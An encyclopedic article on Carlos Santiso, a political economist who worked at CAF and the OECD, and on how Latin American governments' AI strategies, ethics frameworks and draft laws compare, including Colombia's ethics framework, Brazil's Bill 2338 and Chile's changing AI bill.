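# Carlos Santiso on national AI strategies and regional AI governance in Latin America

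## Santiso's work and his general position on AI in government

Carlos Santiso is a political economist who has spent most of his career in development banks and aid agencies, working on how governments run. From September 2018 he directed the work on digital innovation in government at CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. He then moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries that compares policies, to head its division for digital, innovative and open government. In both posts, his work on artificial intelligence (AI) focused mainly on governments' own use of it and what a state needs before it can use AI well. Latin American governments have approached that problem through national strategies, ethics frameworks and draft laws, and Santiso contributed to some of the studies comparing these efforts.

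Santiso's involvement in these texts varies considerably. He has written few texts on AI under his own name. Much of the detailed judgment on Latin America is in institutional reports that other people drafted, with Santiso as a contributor or as head of the office, so a finding in one of those reports is not necessarily his opinion.

### From governance reform to AI

Santiso began his career in the French prime minister's office in 1995–96, according to the World Economic Forum's *Carlos Santiso*, a profile from his CAF years. He spent the rest of the 1990s at International IDEA, a Stockholm-based organization that supports democracy, and advised Britain's aid ministry on governance from Lima and Glasgow from 2002 to 2007. He managed governance work at the African Development Bank in Tunis from 2007 to 2011. He then joined the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) in Washington, the other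 large development lender in Latin America, where he ran a division on the institutional capacity of the state and later one on innovation in services for citizens. In 2018 he became head of a new CAF directorate in Bogotá.

Santiso turned to AI late in his career. A more recent profile on the World Economic Forum's Japanese site lists a doctorate in comparative political economy from Johns Hopkins University and a long record of writing on public governance and corruption. That background probably explains why he treats AI more as a problem of administration than of technology. At CAF he led specialists in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. ENAP, Brazil's national school of public administration, singled out his regional initiative on "govtech" (start-ups that build technology for governments) in *Carlos Santiso*. He discusses govtech in almost everything he has written about AI.

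He seems to have joined the OECD in 2022. In an undated essay he wrote there, he calls the OECD staff his "new team" and describes a joint OECD/CAF study from that year as recent. The World Governments Summit's *Dr. Carlos Santiso* lists him as head of division on a February 2024 panel about AI in government services. Catalonia's digital administration body, AOC, announced a talk by him in March 2025 under a slightly longer version of the title, and the acknowledgements of *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD report from September 2025, still name him as head.

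Santiso headed the division until at least the September 2025 report, but his position in late 2026 is less clear. In February 2026 the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) named Gillian Dorner as acting head, without explanation. In June the OECD (2026) published its *Digital Government Outlook* from another division, with many of the same drafters and no mention of Santiso. By then "open government" had moved into the name of the anti-corruption division. These changes look like a reorganisation, possibly one in which his old division disappeared. The OECD.AI profile *Carlos Santiso* gives him the old title, but such profiles can be out of date; the World Economic Forum's older one still has him in Bogotá.

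### CAF, the OECD and the terms

CAF is a lender owned mainly by governments of the region. It also pays for studies, holds events and advises ministries, and most of its AI work is of this kind. CAF's *AI, a tool for transformation* reports progress in seven countries, where the bank and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, have helped with drafting AI policy, controlled trials of new rules, and training.

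The OECD does not lend money. It influences governments partly through non-binding standards, such as the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which non-member countries may also adopt, and partly by comparing governments with one another. For its Digital Government Index, governments answer a survey, and the OECD scores them from 0 to 1 on six dimensions, such as how well public bodies share data and how far they design services around users. Within each dimension it looks for a strategy, the means to carry it out, implementation and monitoring. The average for OECD countries rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, and Chile and Costa Rica were among the four countries with the most pronounced gains. The index covers the groundwork for digital government. As the OECD points out, it does not measure how digital a particular service is or how many people use it, so a government can rise in the ranking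 before its citizens notice any difference.

Three kinds of document recur in the debate about AI in Latin America. A national AI strategy sets goals, priorities and actions, usually without the force of law. An ethics framework offers principles and tools for responsible use, and compliance is usually voluntary. AI regulation consists of binding legal rules. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when an agency ignores them. An agency that misses a strategy's target faces embarrassment, one that departs from an ethics framework may face no consequences, and one that breaches a regulation breaks the law.

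The boundaries are not always clear. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision Making, one of Santiso's own examples, requires government agencies to fill in a questionnaire about any system that may produce automated decisions, and the resulting risk score determines what they must do next. The directive is binding, but it covers the state's own use of AI and is far from a general law on the technology. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, groups binding and non-binding instruments together as "guardrails", which is reasonable for a manual on managing risk but less helpful for anyone who wants to know which promises a citizen could enforce.

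### The CAF report of 2021

CAF's main publication on the subject from Santiso's time there is *Experiencia*, a regional report from September 2021 (the bank styles it "ExperiencIA", after the Spanish abbreviation for AI). This introductory report explains the basic concepts, describes how far Latin American governments had adopted AI, and recounts experiences that might help other governments put an AI policy into practice. Outside experts contributed to it. Santiso later wrote that he had led CAF's work on AI in the public sector, so he bears responsibility for the report's direction, though not necessarily for its wording.

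CAF's event programme, *AI Experience* (2021), lists Santiso as introducing the regional report and closing the event, after sessions on data infrastructure, AI's possible effects on public employment and lessons from its use in the pandemic. Microsoft, Telefónica and C4IR.CO, a Colombian technology centre, were partners in the event, and Microsoft's regional director joined the discussion of public employment. Companies with technology to sell to governments thus helped stage the launch of a report that encouraged governments to use such technology, though this does not discredit the report.

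At the launch, the bank said that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its value depends on how and for what people use it. CAF (2021) drew a more specific conclusion from the event. For AI to have its full effect in the region's public sector, it said, governments had to make and carry out policies on ethical principles, adopt rules for governing data and algorithms, backed by regulation, and prepare their workforce. It did not cite a lack of suitable technology. All three tasks fall to the state, and states in the region found them difficult long before AI.

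CAF then turned the report into a series of short policy briefs. The second, *Uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (2022), recommends that the public sector pay particular attention to the privacy, confidentiality and security of data, and to ethical policies that protect social welfare. Its stated aim was modest, to raise awareness of the opportunities and difficulties, and its advice is general. A separate note summarises a study CAF commissioned on responsible-use policies. These are the bank's positions, and they are Santiso's only in the sense that he ran the directorate.

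### Who wrote the OECD/CAF report

The OECD, in collaboration with CAF, published the more influential study in 2022. According to the OECD, the study (the "OECD/CAF report") aimed to give national governments in Latin America and the Caribbean a baseline of what the region was doing and could do with AI in the public sector, and to identify possible next steps. Later sections use the report to compare strategies and discuss gaps in state capacity, so its authorship should be described carefully.

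The acknowledgements in the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* credit Santiso, as a CAF director, and three of his CAF colleagues with "guidance, contributions and input". Jamie Berryhill, an innovation specialist at the OECD, and Ricardo Zapata, a consultant on digital government policy, drafted the report. Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi, then acting head of the OECD division that produced it, provided strategic direction and revised the text. Officials across the region supplied information through interviews, and Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay organised fact-finding missions.

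So he was a sponsor and adviser who had real influence over the project but no recorded part in drafting it. Berryhill, Ubaldi and Zapata later managed the 2025 report in the division that Santiso headed, and Berryhill and Zapata also helped draft the 2026 *Outlook*, in which he does not appear. If the OECD's writing on AI in government has a consistent voice across these years, it is at least as much theirs as his. The OECD/CAF report is evidence of Santiso's own opinion only where he repeats a finding under his own name, which he clearly does in one case, Colombia's strategy.

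### What Santiso argues

Santiso makes that case in his fullest signed statement on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, an essay for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI). The essay grew out of a conference in Brussels. Global Government Forum, an outlet for civil servants, also published it and identified Santiso as an OECD head of division.

Santiso begins by arguing that discussions of AI tend to treat governments as conveners who build agreement, financiers of research and start-ups, or regulators, and give too little attention to their role as major users. He writes that AI can make governments more efficient by automating tasks, more effective by improving predictions and so decisions, and more responsive by tailoring services to the people who need them. He calls AI a "game changer" that is likely to "reset" governments, but the rest of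 the essay, which covers the conditions for this, is much more cautious.

The first condition is a strategy made for the public sector. Santiso accepts that scattered experiments teach useful lessons, but he doubts that they scale without a plan. More than 60 countries had a national AI strategy when he wrote, but he says some amount to a list of principles or a checklist of projects. In his view, an actionable strategy needs specific actions tied to objectives, measurable goals, someone responsible for each, deadlines, funding and a way of monitoring the result. He cites Colombia's strategy as one of the few with all of these, and notes that monitoring is rare. In his experience, following through on commitments is one of the main difficulties.

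This checklist is sensible, but it covers only what a strategy document should contain. Santiso presents no evidence that Colombia's strategy produced better services than a vaguer one would have, and a plan that names a responsible official and a budget line can lose both at the next change of government. His point about monitoring has held up better. In its 2026 results, the OECD still saw room for bolder efforts by its own members to monitor and evaluate digital strategies and investments, and most of those members are richer than the countries CAF lends to.

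Santiso's second theme is accountability, where he asks for more than the usual principles. He argues that governments must meet a higher standard than companies, and that this requires auditors, ombudsmen, the bodies that set policy and the agencies that build the systems to work together. He concedes that these groups have often had an uneasy relationship. The essay's best evidence is a review by the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements, with serious risks of bias and security breaches. Most of his other examples show only that a programme exists, while this one reports what an inspection found. The Netherlands is a wealthy country with a competent audit office, so it's hard to see why unaudited systems elsewhere would do better.

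His third point is what he calls the "three Ps": people, partnerships and procurement. Public servants need to understand AI well enough to judge its uses and trade-offs, though not all of them have to become experts. Governments should work with outsiders, especially govtech start-ups, and learn to buy technology more flexibly. Many of his models are Latin American: a training programme in Argentina, Chile's Data Observatory and its directive on innovative procurement, and Start-Up Brazil. He also praises the GovTech Leaders Alliance, though this praise may deserve slightly less weight because CAF, his former employer, had backed the alliance along with the government of Colombia.

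Santiso identifies the weak point in this programme, which is that outside expertise helps a government only if its own staff have expertise to match. Officials who don't understand a product cannot specify it, test it or refuse it. If he is right, partnerships cannot replace skilled staff, and the administrations that most need help from start-ups are the least able to use it. Santiso does not explain in the essay how a government with few skilled staff should begin.

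### Regulation, and the evidence since

Santiso has said little in his own words about regulating AI in the wider economy. The essay mentions the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, only in passing. In June 2023 he gave an interview to students at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government about governments as both consumers and regulators of AI. The notes to the Oxford Policy Pod's *Unleashing the power of AI* (2023) say that he reflected on how to achieve "agile and intelligent" regulation that would harness AI's benefits and deal with its problems. Those adjectives, which are the producers', suggest that he wants rules that can adapt, but they do not show whether he supports or opposes a general AI law of the kind several Latin American legislatures have debated.

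His next piece on the subject, an August 2024 post that the OECD.AI profile lists under his name, is about whether governments are ready for AI. It introduced the OECD's June 2024 working paper *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which groups the gains from AI under productivity, responsiveness and accountability. Santiso's earlier essay had treated accountability as a condition that governments must meet before anyone should trust their algorithms. In the working paper, it is also something that AI might improve. The two ideas are compatible, but the second is more optimistic, and it would be a stretch to attribute it to Santiso's essay.

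The office as a whole takes a similarly hopeful but cautious view. Speaking about the 2025 report in eolas Magazine's *Governing with AI*, Zapata said that AI is not a cure for low trust in government, but that strategic and responsible use can support some of the things trust depends on. CAF took a similar position in 2021.

The 2025 report is the best available check on Santiso's general position, though his own division co-ordinated it. The OECD (2025) examined 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government and reported that many initiatives were still stuck at the pilot stage. That finding fits his warning about experiments that do not scale, but it fits the talk of a "reset" less well, at least as of 2025. It also cannot show that a missing strategy was the cause, since pilots also stall because they lack money or usable data, or because the tool does not work well.

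Nearly all OECD member governments had adopted AI by September 2026, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). The paper focuses on systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The group's members, who come from governments, think these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Santiso's essay does not discuss such systems, but his demand that auditors and agencies work out together who is accountable for an algorithm still applies to them. That demand becomes harder to meet when an official sets only the goal and the limits.

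## How the countries' strategies, ethics frameworks and laws compare

The 2022 OECD/CAF report covers 17 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. It mostly compares their strategies and statements of principle, and also draws on interviews with officials and a survey of digital-government agencies. These sources are good evidence of what a government planned and how precisely, but much weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. Several of those governments have since left office, and much of the activity has moved from strategies to laws, so the results describe an earlier period.

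### The 2022 comparison

The OECD's chapter in the report, *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, counts seven countries whose governments had published a national AI strategy or were preparing one: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. It excludes broader digital agendas, which most governments had. The count is otherwise generous and includes Peru, which had only a draft. It also includes Mexico, which launched the region's first strategy in March 2018. A new administration took office there that December and halted much of the digital work, and the OECD and CAF could not get the Mexican government to clarify whether the strategy still applied.

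Mexico's text was not public, so the OECD reviewed the other six, checking each for the features that help a plan get carried out.

| Country | Objectives and actions | Measurable goals | Responsible actors | Time frames | Funding | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
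| Colombia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peru (draft) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uruguay | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Argentina's marks are a little high, because it gets full credit for naming responsible actors even though its plan assigns them to broad themes rather than individual actions. The OECD acknowledges that these features do not guarantee success.

Santiso praised Colombia's strategy based on nearly the same checklist, but he had advised on the report, so his praise does not independently confirm this result. He does not appear to have published a comparison of the other countries' strategies under his own name.

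The OECD also looked for a section on government's own use of AI and found one in every strategy it could read. For Mexico, it relied on people who had helped write the strategy. Uruguay's strategy was entirely about the public sector, while Chile's concentrated on industry.

A different set of seven countries, which included Costa Rica but not Uruguay, had adhered to the OECD AI Principles. These call for AI that benefits people, respects rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter of the report, adds that the governments of Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay had written or were writing their own principles.

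In its charts of national capacity, on subjects from bias to accountability, the OECD rated every country that adhered to its Principles as showing "solid commitment" or better. It therefore counted adherence to its own standard as evidence of capacity. In the chapter's text, however, the OECD found that governments had not yet made most of their transparency commitments actionable, and in most cases it had no clear evidence that they had implemented their accountability rules. Of 11 governments that answered its survey, seven, including some that had adhered to the Principles, called insufficient guidance on the ethical use of data a strong or moderate barrier.

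### From strategies to bills

*Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) reports 716 regulatory instruments on AI in 23 countries and territories as of 3 July 2026. The count comes from a database at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, which includes binding rules and proposals at national and lower levels of government. Brazil has 212, Mexico 126, Colombia 101, Argentina 95 and Peru 73.

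Only 113 of the 716 instruments, fewer than one in six, had been approved, and many of those are narrow. Another 423 were still pending and 165 had been shelved. The researchers also sort all 716 by how closely they relate to AI. General AI laws and bills make up 109. Another 268 deal mainly with AI but on a single topic, such as a change to the criminal code, and 166 are wider laws with a substantial part on AI, such as data protection acts. A further 91 authorise the use of AI in fields like health or justice, and 82 mention it only in passing.

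Before 2023, there were never more than 38 new instruments in a year. There were 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. Gutiérrez's database lists only 26 for the first half of 2026, so unless recent bills are slow to reach it, the surge has subsided. He nevertheless describes it as a regulatory "tsunami" that has not let up. His other worry, that legislatures lack the capacity to debate so many bills seriously, seems better founded.

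### Colombia, the model case

The sequence from strategy to ethics framework to practical tools is easiest to follow in Colombia. Its 2019 strategy committed the government to writing an ethics framework. A consultation draft followed in 2020, then discussions with companies, universities, NGOs and international organisations, and the government launched the final version on 12 October 2021. The framework is voluntary and addresses both public bodies and companies.

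The OECD lists ten principles in the framework, including privacy, human control, non-discrimination and the rights of young people. It also lists 14 tools and shows which principles each one serves. An algorithm assessment, for example, serves all ten, and a privacy impact assessment serves three. In *The Colombian case*, Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio count nine principles and eight tools, partly because they treat transparency and explanation as one principle.

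The best-known tool is a public register of algorithms, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Agencies that use AI describe the project, the ethical risks they see, and how they are addressing those risks and preventing discrimination. They also provide a contact for citizens' questions and objections. Agencies face no sanction for ignoring the framework, but Muñoz and colleagues expect publicity to encourage compliance through a "positive competition" between agencies for a good reputation.

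That might be enough for one of their examples, a system that recommends fertiliser to farmers based on soil data. It is harder to accept for another, the national adoption agency's use of AI in interviews that assess whether applicants are suitable to adopt a child. A family wrongly turned down needs a way to appeal, which an agency's concern for its reputation does not provide.

Guio wrote the framework, so the paper is an insider's account. It calls the framework the only policy document in Latin America with concrete tools for applying ethical principles. This is an overstatement, since the OECD credits Mexico and Uruguay with guides for assessing an algorithm's impact. But the paper does acknowledge that some of Colombia's principles lack methods for putting them into practice.

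Colombia was also the only country in the region with serious monitoring. One system tracked every action in the strategy and reported to the bodies responsible, including the Presidency. One dashboard tracked public-sector AI projects, and another, open to the public, tracked the ethics framework. The OECD's description, which relies partly on Colombian officials, shows that these tools existed or were under development, but not that they led anyone to change what they were doing.

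CAF's documented role is small and came late. With the IDB and the World Bank, it worked with the government on an AI Expert Mission, a group of ten national and international specialists launched nine days after the final ethics framework. According to the OECD, the mission covered jobs and skills, and the use of technology to protect the environment. The OECD's account of the ethics framework mentions no role for CAF, though it may have had one. However, CAF helped produce the report in which this government, its partner, came out best, which is a reason to want outside evidence.

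Colombia's Congress has been receiving AI bills since 2020, and some have been shelved. One narrow bill that passed in 2025 increases the penalty for impersonation when the offender uses AI. According to Gutiérrez and Hurtado, the Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026.

### Uruguay and Argentina

Uruguay did poorly on the OECD's checklist because its strategy had no named actors, deadlines, budget or monitoring. But unlike most of the higher-scoring countries, it had a questionnaire for managers of projects that use machine learning, issued by AGESIC, its digital government agency. It asks whether the system will replace a human decision, whether the effects can be reversed, whether staff can override the result and how a person can appeal. A ministry official could use it immediately, which is not true of most strategies. The questionnaire didn't count towards the OECD result because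 the checklist covered only the strategy document.

A questionnaire also has limits, especially when a government buys a system it cannot inspect. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by the Web Foundation, a group that campaigned for an open internet, that Uruguay relied on a private "black box" to help allocate police resources. As for the legal position in 2026, Uruguay is not among the five countries that dominate the Andes database, and the other 18 countries and territories together account for only 109 instruments. Gutiérrez and Hurtado do not discuss Uruguay, and their count does not measure how well its strategy has worked.

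Argentina's plan was more ambitious. It had 11 themes, one of them the use of AI in government, and proposed a public supercomputing cluster and an AI innovation lab. It set measurable goals but identified no funding for them. Two new bodies, an observatory and an ethics committee, were to write an ethics framework. Argentina needed one. In the province of Salta, civil society had criticized an algorithm meant to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout, partly because outsiders could not tell how it reached its conclusions.

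By 2026 Argentina had issued ethical guidelines, according to Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic whose views Gutiérrez and Hurtado report. It also had 95 instruments in the Andes database. Some of that activity is provincial, so a company or agency there may eventually face different rules in different provinces.

### Brazil's long wait

Brazil's 2021 strategy tied with Peru's draft for the lowest score. The OECD found hardly any measurable goals in Brazil's strategy apart from using AI in at least 12 public services by 2022, and the government had not yet released the ethical principles it promised. Brazil has since begun writing one of the region's most closely watched AI laws but has not finished it.

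Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, based on their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings there between May and September. The executive has also proposed a companion bill to create a national system for regulating and governing AI, discussed in an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

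In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on Brazil's AI bill. Lins (2026) reports his reasons in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*: the deputy in charge of the text had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. By mid-July Congress had postponed the bill until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Senate's news service counted 37 other proposals attached to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) discussed its requirement that AI developers pay rights holders.

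Meanwhile, the Superior Electoral Court issued rules on generative AI in elections in 2024 and again imposed demanding requirements on companies in 2026. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), a Chamber committee approved a smaller bill on consumers' rights, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. Congress also has a bill on AI governance in the public sector, the subject closest to Santiso's work.

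### Chile changes direction

Chile's 2021 policy and its action plan tied with Argentina's for the second-best score. The Chilean documents named someone responsible for each action and gave start dates, but they did not include end dates, funding or monitoring. The policy did not propose a general AI law. According to Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile, whose views Gutiérrez and Hurtado report, its drafters wanted good laws on data protection, cybersecurity and digital government as a foundation.

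Members of Chile's Congress proposed a general AI law in 2023. Zaror considered their text technically weak, and in 2024 President Gabriel Boric's government replaced it with a bill that largely followed the structure of the European Union's AI Act. President José Antonio Kast's government now wants to replace that bill. In T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, calls it "incongruous" and objects to its European emphasis on preventing risks and imposing prohibitions. She looks to the United States and Singapore for an alternative intended to attract investment. Experts quoted in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

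Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported in November that her draft had quickly drawn objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. One objection concerned a tax break that would let technology firms write off investments immediately. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* nonetheless describes an AI systems bill moving forward in the Senate, which aims to fit the rules to each technology's context and actual impact.

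A narrower Chilean bill, against deepfakes, has advanced more easily. Chile's deputies gave it general approval in July 2026, with 128 votes in favour, and it would create a right to "digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026), which appears to cover the same bill, adds that heirs could act against unauthorised AI recreations of a dead relative.

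Chile also has sectoral rules that attract little notice. Its Council for Transparency mapped the algorithms used by the state and found agencies allocating social benefits by algorithm without people knowing or being able to complain. As a result, citizens gained new channels for explanation and appeal, without the need for a general AI law. A 2022 law also lets labour inspectors examine the algorithms of delivery and transport platforms, but Zaror knew of no inspection that had done so.

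### Borrowed rules

Zaror uses Chile's European-style bill to argue that Latin American governments copy foreign rules too readily. She describes a "regulatory anxiety" after the EU acted, in which officials felt pressed to legislate before they understood what they were regulating. Gutiérrez calls the danger "institutional mimicry", which means copying a framework without the institutions that support it elsewhere.

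She criticizes the bill's definition of an AI system, which is taken from the OECD and which technical experts find too broad and imprecise. This matters because the definition determines whom the law covers. She also criticizes the bill for leaving liability to the general rules of the Civil Code. Those rules would overlap with existing special regimes, such as strict liability in road traffic, under which a person can owe compensation without being at fault. A court dealing with a self-driving car crash could then face more uncertainty than it does now.

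One argument for shared standards is that digital-government officials in earlier OECD research cited the lack of common standards and frameworks more often than any other obstacle to adopting AI and other new technologies. Common rules can also help small administrations share expertise and buy systems together. The OECD has an interest in promoting its own standards, but countries in the region have borrowed usefully from abroad. Mexico adapted its impact guide from Canada's, and Colombia based its register on those of two European cities.

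Peru complicates the argument, because it wrote its own law and still struggles to enforce its rules. In July 2023 it became the first country in Latin America with a law dedicated to promoting AI. The law is short and sets out principles without concrete obligations. It uses Peru's own definition of AI, but Mejía thinks the OECD's is better, the reverse of the complaint in Chile. A regulation of September 2025 added the detail. It bans some uses and restricts high-risk ones, in a simplified version of the European scheme. Public bodies must assess the impact of high-risk systems, but for companies this is voluntary. The national authority cannot inspect or fine companies, which is the responsibility of several other agencies.

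So whether a rule is foreign seems to matter less than what the state must do to apply it. A definition or a questionnaire is easy to borrow, and a government can correct it later. A European-style system of risk categories, assessments and graded penalties needs inspectors who can examine an algorithm, and a country without them will have trouble whether it copied the law or wrote its own. Zaror's objection is strongest against borrowing this kind of system. Chile's new government still faces the problem after turning to Singapore, whose administration is also very different from its own.

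Santiso does not appear to have taken a position on Brazil's Bill 2338, Chile's bill or Peru's law in any signed article or interview. In the OECD/CAF report, the OECD thought that legislation might work well in a region where officials pay close attention to the letter of the law, but warned that laws become outdated quickly and can discourage public servants from trying anything new. It offered adaptable frameworks as another option.

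Gutiérrez and Hurtado draw a more definite lesson from Peru and Chile, that governments should find a gap in existing law and close it with a specific rule. Targeted reforms do pass more easily, as the criminal-law changes in Peru and Colombia show, but Chile's unused inspection power suggests that applying them is harder. They also advise governments to coordinate strategy, ethics and law. Peru approved its national strategy only in April 2026, nearly three years after its law, and still has no ethical guidelines. Its regulation filled the gap with prohibitions and duties that arguably belong in an act of Congress. Those duties take effect in stages between September 2026 and September 2030, and Mejía expects companies to resist enforcement by arguing that the law never provided for them.

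## Why plans stall: gaps in state capacity and institutions

A strategy can meet every item on the OECD's checklist, as Colombia's did, and still leave a ministry unable to build or run an AI system. The ministry needs leaders who will back the project and settle disputes between agencies. It also needs usable data, staff who understand the technology, money, a way to buy what the state cannot make, and somewhere to run the software. The OECD/CAF report examines each of these requirements. Strength in one generally doesn't make up for the lack of another, so a project with a generous budget still fails if its data are unusable.

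### How the OECD rated the governments

The OECD sorted the 17 governments into five groups. Colombia and Uruguay led the region. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru came next, with strong commitment but less mature work. Costa Rica and Mexico followed, with Mexico placed there partly because its current priorities were unclear. Barbados and Panama showed "initial capacity", for example through data protection laws not written with AI in mind. The Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica and Paraguay also showed it, though a little less clearly. Bolivia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela needed significant effort and possibly help from their neighbours.

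OECD and CAF staff based these judgments on the interviews and survey and on their own research. Each government could then comment on the findings twice. The OECD did not intend its comparisons as a ranking, but they read like one because the first group is called "leaders".

Bolivia, Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela did not answer the survey. Three of them make up the entire bottom group, and the fourth is the one whose priorities the OECD found unclear. The low ratings may well be right, but they could partly reflect missing information.

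The survey results could also make the governments that answered look better than they are. Six said they had a single national data strategy covering subjects such as sharing, ethics and security, but the OECD could confirm a data strategy only for Colombia and Uruguay. The OECD could not check everything, and several of the findings below are what an agency reported about its own government.

### Leadership, data and the choice of problem

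Support from senior leaders makes it safer for officials to try something new, and a coordinating body can stop ministries from working against each other. The OECD's *Building key governance capacities* reports that at least half of the countries had named an organisation to lead on AI. Nearly all the governments that answered had a body to coordinate digital projects in general, which may be enough. The OECD had not yet determined whether separate AI bodies were useful.

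Continuity was a bigger problem. Argentina's strategy began in the president's office, but by the time of the review it had disappeared from official websites, although officials said it was still in effect. Colombia's strategy had firmer support because it was a CONPES document, a policy instrument backed by the presidency. The document secured funding and made a presidential office responsible for carrying out the strategy. CAF was also helping the presidency set up a task force of experts to speed up the work.

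AI plans also depend on data, and someone has to decide which agencies may share records, in what format and under what protections. Most governments in the region had no chief data officer or equivalent to do this, while about half of OECD countries had one. Brazil and Peru had created the post by decree, and Argentina and Mexico had people doing a comparable job without the formal title. Colombia was still defining the national role but already required every public institution to appoint a technology director who also looked after its data. The OECD found only one clear, dedicated data strategy in the region, Uruguay's, and it gave little detail on how to apply its principles.

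An agency with good data can still choose the wrong project. In interviews, senior officials repeatedly said it was hard to start from a public problem instead of a technology, and those from the most digitally advanced governments said so most clearly. Chilean officials said that confusion about what certain technologies do had led agencies to apply unsuitable ones. Only Colombia and Uruguay appeared to have considered guidance on whether AI is the right tool for a given problem, and only Colombia seemed to have issued any.

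Colombia also let agencies test ideas in its Data Sandbox, a shared space for data experiments. An agency applied with a team of two to six people and a defined goal. The technology ministry assessed the application, advised on method and monitored the pilot, which lasted one to four months. The two teams then validated the results and published them so that others could reuse the data and algorithms. A pilot is much closer to a working service than a strategy is, but even a successful one needs an agency willing to pay for it and staff it afterwards.

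### Skills, money, buying and infrastructure

The OECD chapter *Putting in place key enablers for AI in the public sector* reports that only the Dominican Republic and Uruguay agreed in the survey that their public servants understood AI and its limits. Most governments called digital skills a high priority, and many offered training. In 2019, Colombia opened online courses on AI and digital transformation to more than 25,000 people, including public servants. Enrolment figures like this are weak evidence of what people can do afterwards, and most training in the region was for technical staff. Managers need enough knowledge to negotiate a contract and judge whether a product suits its purpose, even when a contractor runs the system.

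Governments did much less to recruit specialists. The OECD found little evidence of hiring aimed at AI skills, and the exceptions were efforts to hire digital staff more broadly. Brazil planned to add 2,000 professionals by 2022 and had a faster process for hiring some 400 temporary officials. Argentina offered temporary contracts with higher pay to narrow the pay gap with private employers.

Most AI projects drew on the ordinary IT budgets of individual institutions, where they competed with everything else an agency had to maintain. Colombia was again the exception, with a strategy that gave the amount and source of funding for each action. It also had a $5.2 billion digital pact, which covered internet access for poor households and much else, with AI as one possible use. Spain, by contrast, had set aside €100 million specifically for AI in the public sector.

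Governments that lack staff can buy from companies instead, but only a handful had a strategy for purchasing information technology, and none appeared to have a process designed for AI. The OECD's model is Canada, whose government keeps a list of 73 approved suppliers that have shown competence in AI ethics as well as in the technology. Chile came closest in the region, with its directive on innovative procurement and its Data Observatory, a partnership between the state, universities and companies. Trinidad and Tobago was in the bottom group overall, but it had a public company that helps agencies run their purchases.

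The OECD's most favourable finding was on infrastructure, which it called a relative strength of the region. Seven of the 13 governments that answered its survey reported having all five kinds of shared infrastructure it asked about, from data centres to common software. Ecuador was one of the seven, but its officials said in an interview that their planned central data centre was still conceptual. In Panama, ten public bodies were using a data-exchange platform. Chile's similar platform was not yet widely used.

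Santiso does not appear to have published a diagnosis of this kind under his own name, at CAF or at the OECD. He comes closest in the signed essay discussed earlier, where he warns that governments struggle to follow through on commitments and emphasizes skills and procurement. The OECD made the judgments on data leadership, budgets and infrastructure in particular countries, with his input.

### The test of 2023

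The *2023 OECD/IDB Digital Government Index* (OECD/IDB, 2024) applied the OECD's standard method, described earlier, to 23 governments in the region. Officials answered 94 questions about the period from January 2020 to October 2022 and supplied evidence. Staff at the two organisations then checked the answers, and each government approved its final version. The index is not an independent test of the 2022 diagnosis, because Santiso directed the OECD division that co-produced the index, Ricardo Zapata helped write both studies, and many of the same government agencies supplied the answers. It does have the advantage of fixed questions and published weights.

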